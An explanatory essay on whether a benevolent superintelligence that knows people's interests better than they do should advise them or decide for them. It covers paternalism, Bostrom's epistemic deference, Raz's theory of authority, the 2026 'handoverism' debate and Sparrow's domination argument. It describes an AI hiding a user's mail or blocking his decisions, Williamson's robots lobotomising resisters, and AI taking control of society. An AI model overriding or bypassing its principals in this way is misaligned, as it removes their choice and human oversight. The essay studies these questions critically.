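# Benevolent superintelligence that knows human interests better than humans do: the promise and the risks

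## What the idea is and where it came from

A benevolent superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest and wants people's lives to go well for their own sake. Most worries about superintelligence concern a machine that does not care about people. A benevolent one raises a different problem because it might understand what is good for people better than they do, and it is unclear what that would entitle it to do.

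Suppose a 26-year-old violinist is about to give up a place at medical school to join a provincial orchestra, and an AI that has managed his affairs for years correctly predicts that he will regret it by forty. The AI could tell him. It could choose the words and the time most likely to change his mind. It could leave the orchestra's letter buried in his inbox until the offer lapses. With enough authority, it could refuse to process his withdrawal from medical school. The forecast is the same in each case, so something else must explain why some of these actions seem fine and others outrageous. A decision to marry or to refuse surgery would raise the same puzzle.

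### Motive, knowledge and power

The idea combines three properties that can exist separately: benevolence, knowledge and power. The system is benevolent if it aims at people's good for their own sake, whether or not it succeeds. Its knowledge is a better understanding of that good than people have themselves, and its power is the ability to bring the good about without anyone's agreement. A wise friend is benevolent and has some of the knowledge but little power, while a well-meaning minister with a bad theory has plenty of power but lacks the knowledge.

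In *Superintelligence* (2014), which shaped much of the later debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine could understand human interests without being motivated to serve them. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. One of Bostrom's illustrations is a machine with the goal "make us happy" that implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of human brains. A superintelligence would presumably know that nobody meant this, but it would do it anyway because its goal was to satisfy the literal wording.

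Good motives also don't settle how much power an AI can safely have. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that a highly capable AI of virtuous character would pose a serious risk to humanity, though the argument doesn't assume that such an AI would inevitably make people worse off. The paper also describes a risk in building an AI to comply with human authorities even against its own considered judgement, because such an AI is more likely to comply when someone in authority wants to use it for harm.

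An AI's power also depends on its role. An adviser informs people and leaves the choice to them. An agent acts on someone's behalf, within limits that person sets and can change. A ruler decides for people whether or not they have agreed. Bostrom's book uses similar categories. As the study guide SuperSummary condenses them, "oracles" answer questions, "genies" execute commands and "sovereigns" act autonomously. In the violinist's case, the AI that speaks up is advising and the AI that blocks his withdrawal is ruling. The AI that buries the letter is harder to classify, because it is employed as an agent but has quietly made a decision for him as a ruler would.

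Even a superintelligence that only gives advice would have a ruler's power if it could talk anyone into anything. Bostrom warned, when discussing whether people could keep a superintelligence confined, that "human beings are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligent persuader.

### What "knowing better" could mean

Someone can know better about means or about ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of one man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, and another who jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous. The first man is wrong about the facts; if the second is wrong, he is wrong about what matters. A "weak" paternalist would restrain only the first man, while a "strong" one might restrain both. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, further distinguishes judging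 people's values mistaken by a standard internal to their own outlook, which may include their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging them by a standard wholly outside it. The violinist might overrate orchestral salaries, undervalue security by his own deeper standards, or simply care less about security than the AI thinks a person should.

It is easiest to accept that a superintelligence would know more than people do about the means to their ends, such as pay, injury rates and how similar people fared fifteen years later. Whether it would also know better about the ends themselves depends on what well-being is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the standard division of theories into those based on pleasure, desire and objective goods, and "knowing better" means something different under each.

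Hedonism holds that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. Knowing someone's interests better then means forecasting their feelings better, an empirical skill that later events can vindicate. Regret counts only to the extent that it is painful, so if fourteen happy years in the orchestra outweigh a bad patch at forty, the violinist chose well despite the regret. Robert Nozick objected with a thought experiment about an "experience machine", which gives the person plugged into it whatever experiences he most values, such as writing a great novel, while none of it really happens. A hedonist AI of superhuman skill would have a strong reason to plug everyone in. Many philosophers think the thought experiment refutes hedonism, but the encyclopedia cautions against dismissing the theory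 so quickly, since the intuition against the machine may itself be mistaken.

Desire theories identify well-being with getting what one wants. They need some way of choosing among wants, because an angry adolescent with a gun to his own head may, at that moment, want above all to spite his mother. Philosophers therefore turned to desires over a whole life, giving priority to desires about its overall shape. But this version still has trouble with the case of an orphan monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. When someone offers him work outside as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no conception of either life, though he might well have been happier as a gardener. This case pushes the theory towards informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if fully informed and reasoning well.

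Here the AI's claim looks strong, since an uninformed person cannot consult his informed preferences. But according to the encyclopedia, a desire theory holds that a person benefits only from getting what he actually desires. If the monk would love gardening but does not yet want it, putting him in the garden does nothing for him until he comes to want it. Anyone who insists that it benefits him anyway has adopted a theory of objective goods. So an AI that accepts the desire theory and foresees the monk's delight has a reason to show him the garden, but much less reason to assign him there.

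Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. On this view, knowing a person's interests better means knowing better what belongs on the list and how much each item matters in that person's life. The only evidence for this is reflective judgement, which is ultimately true of the other two theories as well. The list may also include autonomy, in the sense of living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If it does, every time the AI overrides a person's choice, it destroys some of the good the override was supposed to deliver, and it must count that loss.

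None of these theories covers what anyone may do with the knowledge. A person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still think that nobody may ever force it on an adult.

### From following instructions to correcting people

Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they choose what a system should aim for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether people want an AI to do what they intend or what is good for them, and distinguishes six things designers might align it with. The examples in the last column continue the violinist's story.

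| Target | What the AI does | With the violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Withdraws him from medical school, exactly as dictated |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by it | Withdraws him, and corrects the course code he got wrong |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Observes that he practises six hours a day and has not opened the anatomy textbook |
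| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | Works out what he would choose if he could see himself at forty |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for him, objectively speaking | Compares his health, security, friendships and self-respect in the two careers |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines it | Also considers the patients he would have treated |

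Even an AI that follows a person's intentions departs from their literal words, though towards something they would recognise as what they meant. An AI that infers preferences from behaviour has to make assumptions about how rational people are, because many possible goals fit any behaviour it observes. Both can still be described as following what the person actually wants. An AI that follows informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and informed, begins to correct the person. Gabriel writes that designers would have to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences they observe, so the AI would act on preferences that differ from the ones the person has shown.

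There are good reasons for an AI to serve people's interests rather than just their preferences. People prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they give too little weight to the future. Their preferences also adapt to circumstance. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's remark that people who have known little but misfortune may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than the fortunate would. An AI that served only their stated wishes would help keep them deprived.

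A designer who adopts informed preferences to prevent self-harm will also want some objective standard of interests because, as Hume saw, someone can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any end at all, even self-destruction. Gabriel thinks such a standard has much to recommend it, and that people disagree about the core of well-being less than one might expect. But interests do not settle what is right (stealing may be in someone's interest), and people disagree most about moral values, the last target on the list. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and install it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, treats the matter as unresolved. It asks when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's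 stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote the person's welfare, interests or values. Giving the violinist an honest warning isn't paternalistic because it doesn't interfere with his liberty or autonomy, but burying his letter meets all three conditions, even if he never finds out.

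The "nudge" lies between those two. It is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a way of presenting choices that predictably steers people without forbidding any option. Some employers enrol their staff in a pension by default and let them opt out. Some road authorities paint lane lines closer together at a sharp bend, so that drivers think they are going faster than they are and slow down. An employee can notice the default and undo it, whereas the painted lines work by creating an illusion. An AI that arranged most of what a person reads and hears would have many opportunities to steer that person through similar illusions.

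Soft paternalism applies to people who are uninformed or impaired. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes this condition as a choice not made "in a substantially voluntary way". John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If bystanders cannot warn him because he speaks only Japanese, they may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even when he is neither ignorant nor confused.

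Superintelligence makes the distinction between soft and hard paternalism harder to maintain. If "uninformed" means "knows less than the AI", everyone is uninformed about nearly everything, and soft paternalism permits interference with every choice anyone makes. To keep the two forms apart, we must apply a fixed standard of whether the person understands enough for the decision to be his own, regardless of how much more anyone else understands. Mill's case also depends on the language barrier. An AI that can talk to the man on the bridge has no need to grab his arm unless there is no time to explain or, in the harder case, he could not understand its reasons.

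### Plato, Williamson and Bostrom

The oldest full statement of the idea is Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC. In a passage quoted in Johnson's *The Parable of the Ship*, Socrates says that a sick man must go to the physician, and "he who wants to be governed, to him who is able to govern." For Plato, those able to govern are philosophers, who know what is good for a city and for the people in it. *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Plato attends less to what actual men and women want than to what they would want in the best possible psychological condition. This standard comes close to informed preference, with a philosopher as the judge. Most citizens of the ideal city depend on others to rule them. Socrates maintains that such a city could exist but thinks it very unlikely, partly because philosophical natures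 are so easily corrupted. In the modern version, people assume that engineers have prevented such corruption in a superintelligence and ask whether anything would still be wrong with the arrangement.

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is the classic warning about machines that protect people against their will. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town under a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for free and soon replace the police and the bank tellers. Then they forbid anything that might endanger anyone, which includes most of what people do. They lobotomise those who resist, to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a discovery of his led to a war that destroyed his planet. He designed them so that humans could not exploit them, which is why he cannot stop them when he tries. After they operate on him,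 he says he is happy. The hero goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

The story is partly about machines with a crude idea of harm, but it isn't clear that better forecasting would have saved the town. If pleasure is all that matters, and Sledge's contentment is real and lasting, it is hard to say what he has lost. On the other theories, he is worse off because he no longer has the desires that shaped his life or the capacity to act on them. Williamson said in 1991 that the story's emotional force came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where he felt overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them.

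Bostrom moved the discussion from fiction to the question of how anyone could control a superintelligence, and also proposed deferring to its judgement where it is more likely to be right. Agar thinks the danger is overstated. He reads Bostrom as showing that people could do little if a superintelligence set out to destroy them, but he doesn't think this is evidence that progress in AI will produce one that does. Agar expects machines to gradually acquire the ability to act in the world, which would give people time to make them friendly. If he is right, people will have to decide sooner what to do with a friendly superintelligence.

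Price and Vold, writing as philosophers at Cambridge, divide that question into two problems. The "getting started" problem is how to tell the machines what to look for, clearly enough that they will find it, when people are confused about their own ideals and communities disagree. The "destination" problem is what freedoms people would lose if the machines succeeded. Price and Vold want machines that are ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, because people treat one another and other creatures so badly. Such machines would presumably discourage lapses that people now take for granted, like favouring their own tribe. Losing some freedoms would be welcome, as it was when societies gave up the freedom to keep slaves or to put children to work in factories. But the machines might restrict people so smoothly that nobody noticed the limits, and people would be living in what Price and Vold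 call "a well-curated moral zoo".

On a small scale, an AI that allocated a health system's resources might do it more fairly and efficiently than people can, if somebody specified its goals correctly. Senior doctors would then lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold go on to say that people who give machines general intelligence will have to give them moral authority too, but they don't argue enough for that step. Safety may well require a machine with excellent moral judgement, but such a machine can still leave the decision to the doctors.

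### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Writing for a new team at the AI company OpenAI in August 2026, Ball (2026) asked in *Introducing Intelligence Age* how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that by November, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent, and that company leaders were arguing over a handover, the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction from people to AI. There are now four positions. The first is to let a benevolent superintelligence decide, the second is to refuse it authority however good it is, and the third is to keep it as an assistant under human authority. The fourth is that a system that really cared about people would restrain itself.

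## The case for letting it decide

Most people who would let a benevolent superintelligence decide still put human interests first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the clearest definition of their view from the essayist Scott Alexander, who distinguishes two ideas that critics tend to confuse. "Successionism" is the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. "Handoverism" is the view that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. An AI is aligned, in this sense, if it reliably has the aims people intended.

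Handoverism has a following among people close to the technology. The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of AI safety people working outside the AI labs support some version of it, and that support is higher among those in core roles inside the labs. The estimate is based on a few weeks of conversations with people in and around the labs, which is weak evidence for a percentage. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, also calls the view mainstream among effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good, and extremely unpopular with the general public.

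Some of these people think handing power to an AI would be good, while others are only resigned to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man building AI at one of the big labs who calls rule by an AI "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence arrives, and thinks it is still much better than everyone dying.

### What people would gain

The most popular depiction of the good outcome is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation without scarcity and humans live well under their care. According to Parekh, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both cited the novels when describing a future with AI.

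Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, and road accidents kill more than a million. If a superintelligence understood biology far better than any researcher, it could find treatments that would otherwise take people decades to find. It could also manage power grids and air traffic with fewer mistakes than people make. But it wouldn't need authority over anyone to do much of this. As an adviser, it could design a malaria vaccine and leave health ministries to decide what to do with it.

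Authority makes more difference where people know what would help but can't do it. Imagine twenty boats sharing a fishery. Every skipper knows the stock will collapse if they all keep fishing at the present rate, but a skipper who holds back alone just leaves more fish for the other nineteen. The skippers need someone who can set a quota, check every catch and punish cheats, because better information won't save the fishery.

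The political scientist James Fearon argued in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) that because war destroys lives and property, there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer. States fail to reach these settlements largely because they have reasons to bluff about their strength and can't trust each other to keep promises. A superintelligence that both sides trusted could inspect both armies and report honestly. If it could also punish either side for breaking an agreement, each would have a reason to believe the other's promises. No existing government could do this for the whole world without others suspecting that it was serving itself. A benevolent superintelligence would have no selfish motive, though the Chinese government might still distrust one built in the United States.

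This part of the case is most persuasive to someone who thinks of the state as a service provider. On that view, a government is good if the streets are safe, the courts are fair and the water is clean, and elections are mainly a way to get rid of providers who fail. If an AI did the job better, it would be odd to keep the old provider out of sentiment. However, suppliers have a reason to serve customers well because customers can leave. Citizens who had handed over the state would need some equivalent, and it is hard to say what that would be if the AI also controlled the police.

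### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

Epistemic deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because the other is more likely to be right. Bostrom proposed it as a rule for dealing with a superintelligence. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* condenses the rule into a sentence: a superintelligence is more likely than people are to hold true beliefs, so people should defer to it whenever they feasibly can. Applied to people's own good, the argument goes like this:

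1. On most subjects, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.
2. What is good for people is one of those subjects.
3. When someone else's beliefs on a subject are more likely to be true than ours, we should adopt them where feasible.
4. Therefore, where feasible, we should adopt a superintelligence's beliefs about what is good for people.

Bostrom sees a difficulty in choosing a superintelligence's final goal: "we may not know what we truly want, what is in our interest", as quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a set of reading notes on his book. Designers who wrote their present idea of a good life into a very powerful machine would make their mistakes permanent. Bostrom's answer, "indirect normativity", is to give the machine a way to work out the goal itself. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which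 is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

Suppose the premises are true and, to use invented numbers, the violinist is right 70% of the time when choosing between two options, the AI would be right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 32% of the time, and the AI will be right in about 89% of those disagreements. If the violinist keeps a veto and uses it whenever he disagrees, he will again be right 70% of the time. The veto helps him only if he can pick out the one disagreement in nine where the AI is wrong. Feeling certain won't be enough to identify it, because he presumably feels certain in many of the other eight.

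This is a strong argument for listening to the AI, but it depends on knowing how accurate the AI is on the matter in question. A system that is right 95% of the time overall might be nearly perfect about salaries and poor at predicting whether a particular man can bear to stop playing. Predictions about salaries are also easy to check afterwards. It is much less clear what would count as checking a claim about what makes his life go well, so the premise that a person's good is a subject like any other is the most doubtful of the three. Deferring is also feasible only if people can confirm that the AI is honest and shares their aims.

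Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only about what to believe. The violinist could accept the forecast that he'll regret joining the orchestra by the time he's forty, and still join. Showing that the superintelligence may decide for him, and not just that it is probably right, requires a theory of authority.

### Raz's test for authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his "normal justification thesis", one party normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For example, a patient has a reason to avoid dangerous combinations of drugs. If he avoids them more reliably by following a pharmacist's instructions than by reading the leaflets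 and deciding for himself, the pharmacist passes the test on that matter.

Raz also held that a legitimate directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons behind it. A patient who treats the pharmacist's instruction as one more consideration, and weighs everything again himself, will bring back the mistakes the instruction would have prevented. The violinist does the same when he vetoes the AI every time he disagrees.

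The test seems to favour a superintelligence because it doesn't require an election or anyone's consent. Raz called this a "service conception" of authority, since authorities are there to serve the people they direct. He expected their authority to vary with the person and the subject. A government might have authority over most people about the safety of drugs but not over an expert pharmacologist, and it might have none over a villager about the river he has lived beside all his life. A superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist about drugs and more than the villager about the river, so on this test alone it would have authority over nearly everyone about nearly everything.

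In "The Problem of Authority: Revisiting the Service Conception" (2006), Raz himself set a separate condition that limits authority to matters on which conforming to reason is more important than deciding for oneself. Drug doses and flight paths seem to qualify. Marriage doesn't, because someone who marries a flawless matchmaker's choice may be happier and still have missed something worth having. The violinist's career seems closer to marriage.

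A supporter of handover can accept this limit and still hand over a great deal, since much of what governments do resembles air traffic control. But someone has to choose which decisions to hand over. If people let the AI choose because it is more likely to be right, they will keep only the decisions it leaves to them.

Another problem is that Raz's test compares obedience with acting directly on one's own reasons, whereas a person with a superintelligent adviser would already have heard the best available advice. If advice alone raised the violinist from 70% to 90%, obedience would add another five points instead of twenty-five. Authority would still add a lot where advice isn't enough, as in the fishery, in emergencies that unfold too fast for people to follow, and with people who know what they should do but never do it. These cases include war, but they fall far short of "nearly everything".

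### Alexander's five versions and *AI 2040*

The best-known recent defence of handover is Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover", published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in October 2026. Parekh lists its five versions of handover as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God, and places them on a scale that starts with today's human control.

Four of the names come from human politics and refer to models that distribute power differently. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic and imposed secular reforms on it. The Turkish army later treated itself as the guardian of his principles and removed elected governments that it thought had betrayed them. A guardian like that stays out of ordinary politics until it decides that politics has gone too far. A president runs the executive, normally within a constitution and for a fixed term. A parliament divides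 authority among many members, who can outvote one another. A night-watchman state, in political philosophy, protects people against force, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

A night watchman would have fewer duties than a president, but it might need more power, because it would have to be able to stop anyone on Earth from attacking anyone else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is a separate proposal, with a similar name, from a researcher who works on aligning AI. The researcher expects the period around the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be frightening, and offers the watchman as a first step rather than a final settlement. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea, with nearly the same name, in 2022. This first step appeals to people who fear war and terrorism more than they trust any plan for utopia.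 The watchman would also not interfere with the violinist, since joining an orchestra involves neither force nor fraud.

Teslo understands Alexander to prefer letting a godlike AI decide, and quotes him as saying that if people built one and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People could ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou 2026), a critic who counts Alexander among his role models as a writer describes the same proposal as applying to a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence.

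This argument takes epistemic deference to its limit, concluding that the safest instruction is the one that specifies least. If the AI understands what is good for people better than they do, any detailed instructions they write will contain errors that it would have avoided. Telling it to maximise health, or to protect democracy as people understood it in 2026, would commit everyone to a formula that later generations might regret.

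Whether this argument is right depends mostly on what "fully aligned" means. If it means an AI that always does what is best for people, the argument is circular, because letting such an AI decide is best by definition. If it means an AI that has passed every test people could think of, the tests may have missed something, and under an instruction with no limits, a small flaw in its values would affect everything it did. Detailed instructions would contain mistakes too, but people could read them, argue about them and notice when the AI departed from them.

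Teslo doubts that anyone could determine whether an AI is benevolent, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that people would be unfree under such an AI even if it treated them well. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people, not one or two in charge.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a slower route to superintelligence. The group, which also produced the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, recommends this one as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Teslo regards the scenario as the most concrete account of handover available. Any handover to a superintelligence would also be delayed, and people could use the extra ten years to learn how to check what they were handing power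 to. That makes it much easier to take seriously Alexander's condition that people first satisfy themselves about the AI's alignment.

### Whether people could keep control anyway

Another argument for handover is that people will lose control anyway, so they should give it up deliberately, to an AI they have chosen carefully. If two companies use equally capable AIs but only one requires a manager to approve each step, the faster company will usually win, and its competitors will have to drop the approvals or go out of business. Armies and governments would face the same pressure. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" has observed that organisations, whatever their original purpose, end up hastening the machine future and giving more of themselves to it.

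Roon's remark appears in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which holds that every alternative to handover involves something worse or would soon fall apart, except not building superintelligence. Mowshowitz doesn't recommend handover and would like someone to come up with a better plan. He complains that the leaders of AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted but have no alternative. Several of them, including Amodei, have disowned the idea, although Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing.

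As one alternative, Boaz Barak wants people to use AI monitoring to stay in control and to keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Competition makes it hard for a single company or country to let people keep the final say if its rivals don't, but they might manage it together. Each skipper in the fishery also found it hard to hold back alone, and the skippers solved that with a quota. *AI 2040* assumes that the United States and China could together delay superintelligence for ten years. If they could do that, they might also be able to agree that people should keep authority over it afterwards. A permanent agreement would be harder to maintain than a ten-year one, particularly if every country that broke it got richer. But it would be far from impossible,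 and a handover might be irreversible.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the most familiar argument for trusting a machine over a person. If a car drives more safely than its owner, insisting that the owner drive will get people killed. By the same reasoning, insisting on human government will get people killed if an AI governs better than people do.

The comparison has become less hypothetical as robotaxis have spread. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, report that the leading robotaxi company provides more than 400,000 trips a week. The industry claims robotaxis will save lives and make travel convenient and affordable. Critics say they will increase congestion, undermine public transport and subject everyone to constant surveillance.

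If the industry is right about safety, the comparison is persuasive for driving, because nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anyone, and crashes are easy to count. The passenger still chooses where to go, and regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers over millions of miles and take a bad model off the road.

A city could know the exact robotaxi crash rate and still not know how much congestion to accept in return for cheaper travel, or whether to protect a bus network that fewer people use, because those choices depend on what the city wants from its streets. Walker Smith and Wansley argue that the social impact of robotaxis depends on how governments regulate them, and that some of the benefits may be political, because the cars could make long-standing public policy goals viable. They also discuss what would follow from letting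 one private company dominate. A good driving record doesn't give a company special standing on any of these questions.

Defenders of handover can reply that driving also involves deciding what matters, because every car trades time against risk. A car that never went faster than 20 miles an hour would kill very few people but make journeys frustratingly slow, so whoever programs its speed has made a value judgement. This is true, but it counts against the analogy. The safety record shows how well the car performs at a given trade-off, and people have to choose that trade-off before they can call the record a success.

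A better version of the argument is that an AI could also build up a record on goals, by predicting which decisions people would later endorse. If the violinist had ignored ten of its warnings and come to agree with all ten, he would be foolish to ignore the eleventh. A society could keep a similar record of the AI's political advice. Such a record would be evidence, provided the AI wasn't also shaping what people came to think, as the humanoids did when they operated on Sledge, who then endorsed them. That condition is hard to meet once the AI has the authority to make the decisions, because people tend to accept the lives they have.

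Driving also differs from the violinist's choice because a law against human driving would mainly protect pedestrians and other drivers, whereas an AI that kept the violinist out of the orchestra would be protecting him from himself. The car analogy therefore works best for the parts of a handover that stop people from harming one another, such as the night watchman's job.

### The cost of delay

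People die while they wait for superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that everyone will die if anyone builds it, Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

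Bostrom's paper takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means asking what would be best for people who already exist. A much simpler sum than his shows why this stance can tolerate so much risk. Let R be the years a person has left without superintelligence, S the years they would have if it arrived and went well, and p the probability that it kills them at once. Building it increases their expected years of life if (1 − p) × S is greater than R, which means that p must be less than 1 − R/S. For someone with 40 years left, the results are:

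| Years left if superintelligence goes well | Highest risk of death worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 400 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

How much risk is worth accepting depends almost entirely on how much life superintelligence would add. Someone who expects it to cure cancer and heart disease but not ageing should accept far less risk than someone who expects to live for a thousand years. Bostrom's own, more detailed models allow for progress in safety research, differences in quality of life, people who care less about the distant future, and extra years being worth less the more of them one has. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to benefits for the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

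Someone who would accept a high risk rather than never build superintelligence could still favour waiting to build it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so roughly that share of the people who could have benefited would die during a one-year delay. If the risk of catastrophe today is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people if it brings the risk below about 19.4%. A ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040* is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 14%. (These figures assume that success would add a great many years of life, and they leave out the years people live while waiting, which count slightly in favour of delay.) So someone who shared Bostrom's outlook could support *AI 2040* if they expected a decade of research to cut the risk by a third.

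Bostrom concludes that for many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

Critics object mainly to what the stance leaves out. A person-affecting calculation gives no weight to the future people who would never live if superintelligence killed everyone. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader complained that the conclusion depends heavily on unusual assumptions, which the paper should have put up front. Another pointed out that the title already limits the paper to "existing people". Bostrom says at the start of the paper that finding the best timeline all things considered would require taking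 other important factors into account. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

Even if Bostrom's calculation is correct, it concerns when to build a superintelligence and has little bearing on who should be in charge afterwards. An assistant under human authority could discover the same cures. The delay that matters for handing over control is the time people spend checking what the AI proposes. If a treatment would save a thousand lives a day and a regulator takes a hundred days to approve it, 100,000 people die waiting. That is a strong reason for the regulator to work faster, and to check less as the AI's treatments prove reliable. It is a weaker reason to let the AI approve its own treatments, since a regulator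 who took three days could save most of those lives.

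## The case that even a perfect benefactor would wrong people

A regulator checks an AI's treatments because one of them might be harmful. If the AI were never wrong about what is good for people and wanted nothing else, checking would achieve nothing. Some philosophers would still oppose putting it in charge, because they think a ruler nobody can stop wrongs people however well it treats them.

If even a perfect benefactor would wrong people, a good outcome may not be worth aiming for. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds.

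### Pettit's theory of freedom

On a familiar view of liberty, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with him. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this view can't explain what is wrong with having a kind master. A slave whose owner is fond of him may go for years without receiving an order, but he acts as he likes only because his owner lets him. Pettit's theory, called republicanism after the Roman republic, holds that freedom is the absence of domination.

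In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. The power to interfere is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax inspector interferes with taxpayers, but they can challenge the inspector in court and vote for a different tax law, so the inspector need not dominate them. Without the requirement that the power be arbitrary, every law would make people unfree.

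Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the theory to superintelligence. His argument has five steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Anyone who can interfere in their choices at will, and whom they cannot check, dominates them, however kind.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, and could outwit any attempt to check it.
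4. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do but not what it can do.
5. So people living with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who expects AI research to produce a superintelligence should reconsider the research itself, because making the machine friendly would not solve this problem.

The third step is Sparrow's assumption, taken from writers such as Bostrom, that a superintelligence would have power over people. The argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that people could switch off whenever they liked. In a full handover, though, the assumption would be true because people would have deliberately given the AI that power.

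Sparrow argues that an AI would still dominate people even if it asked them what they wanted and then carried it out. Citizens can be free under a government, he says, because they can ultimately overthrow it if it fails to persuade them. A superintelligence might consult everyone on Earth before each decision, but no one could make it do so.

### The comparison with pets

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers took control, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said people would want this. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes.

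A well-loved dog gets good food, long walks and the run of the house, but its owner decides whether it may breed and, often, when it dies. Sparrow objects that people living under a friendly superintelligence would have the same status as the dog, which runs and plays only because its owner allows it. He doesn't claim that owners usually make bad decisions about their dogs' breeding or death.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

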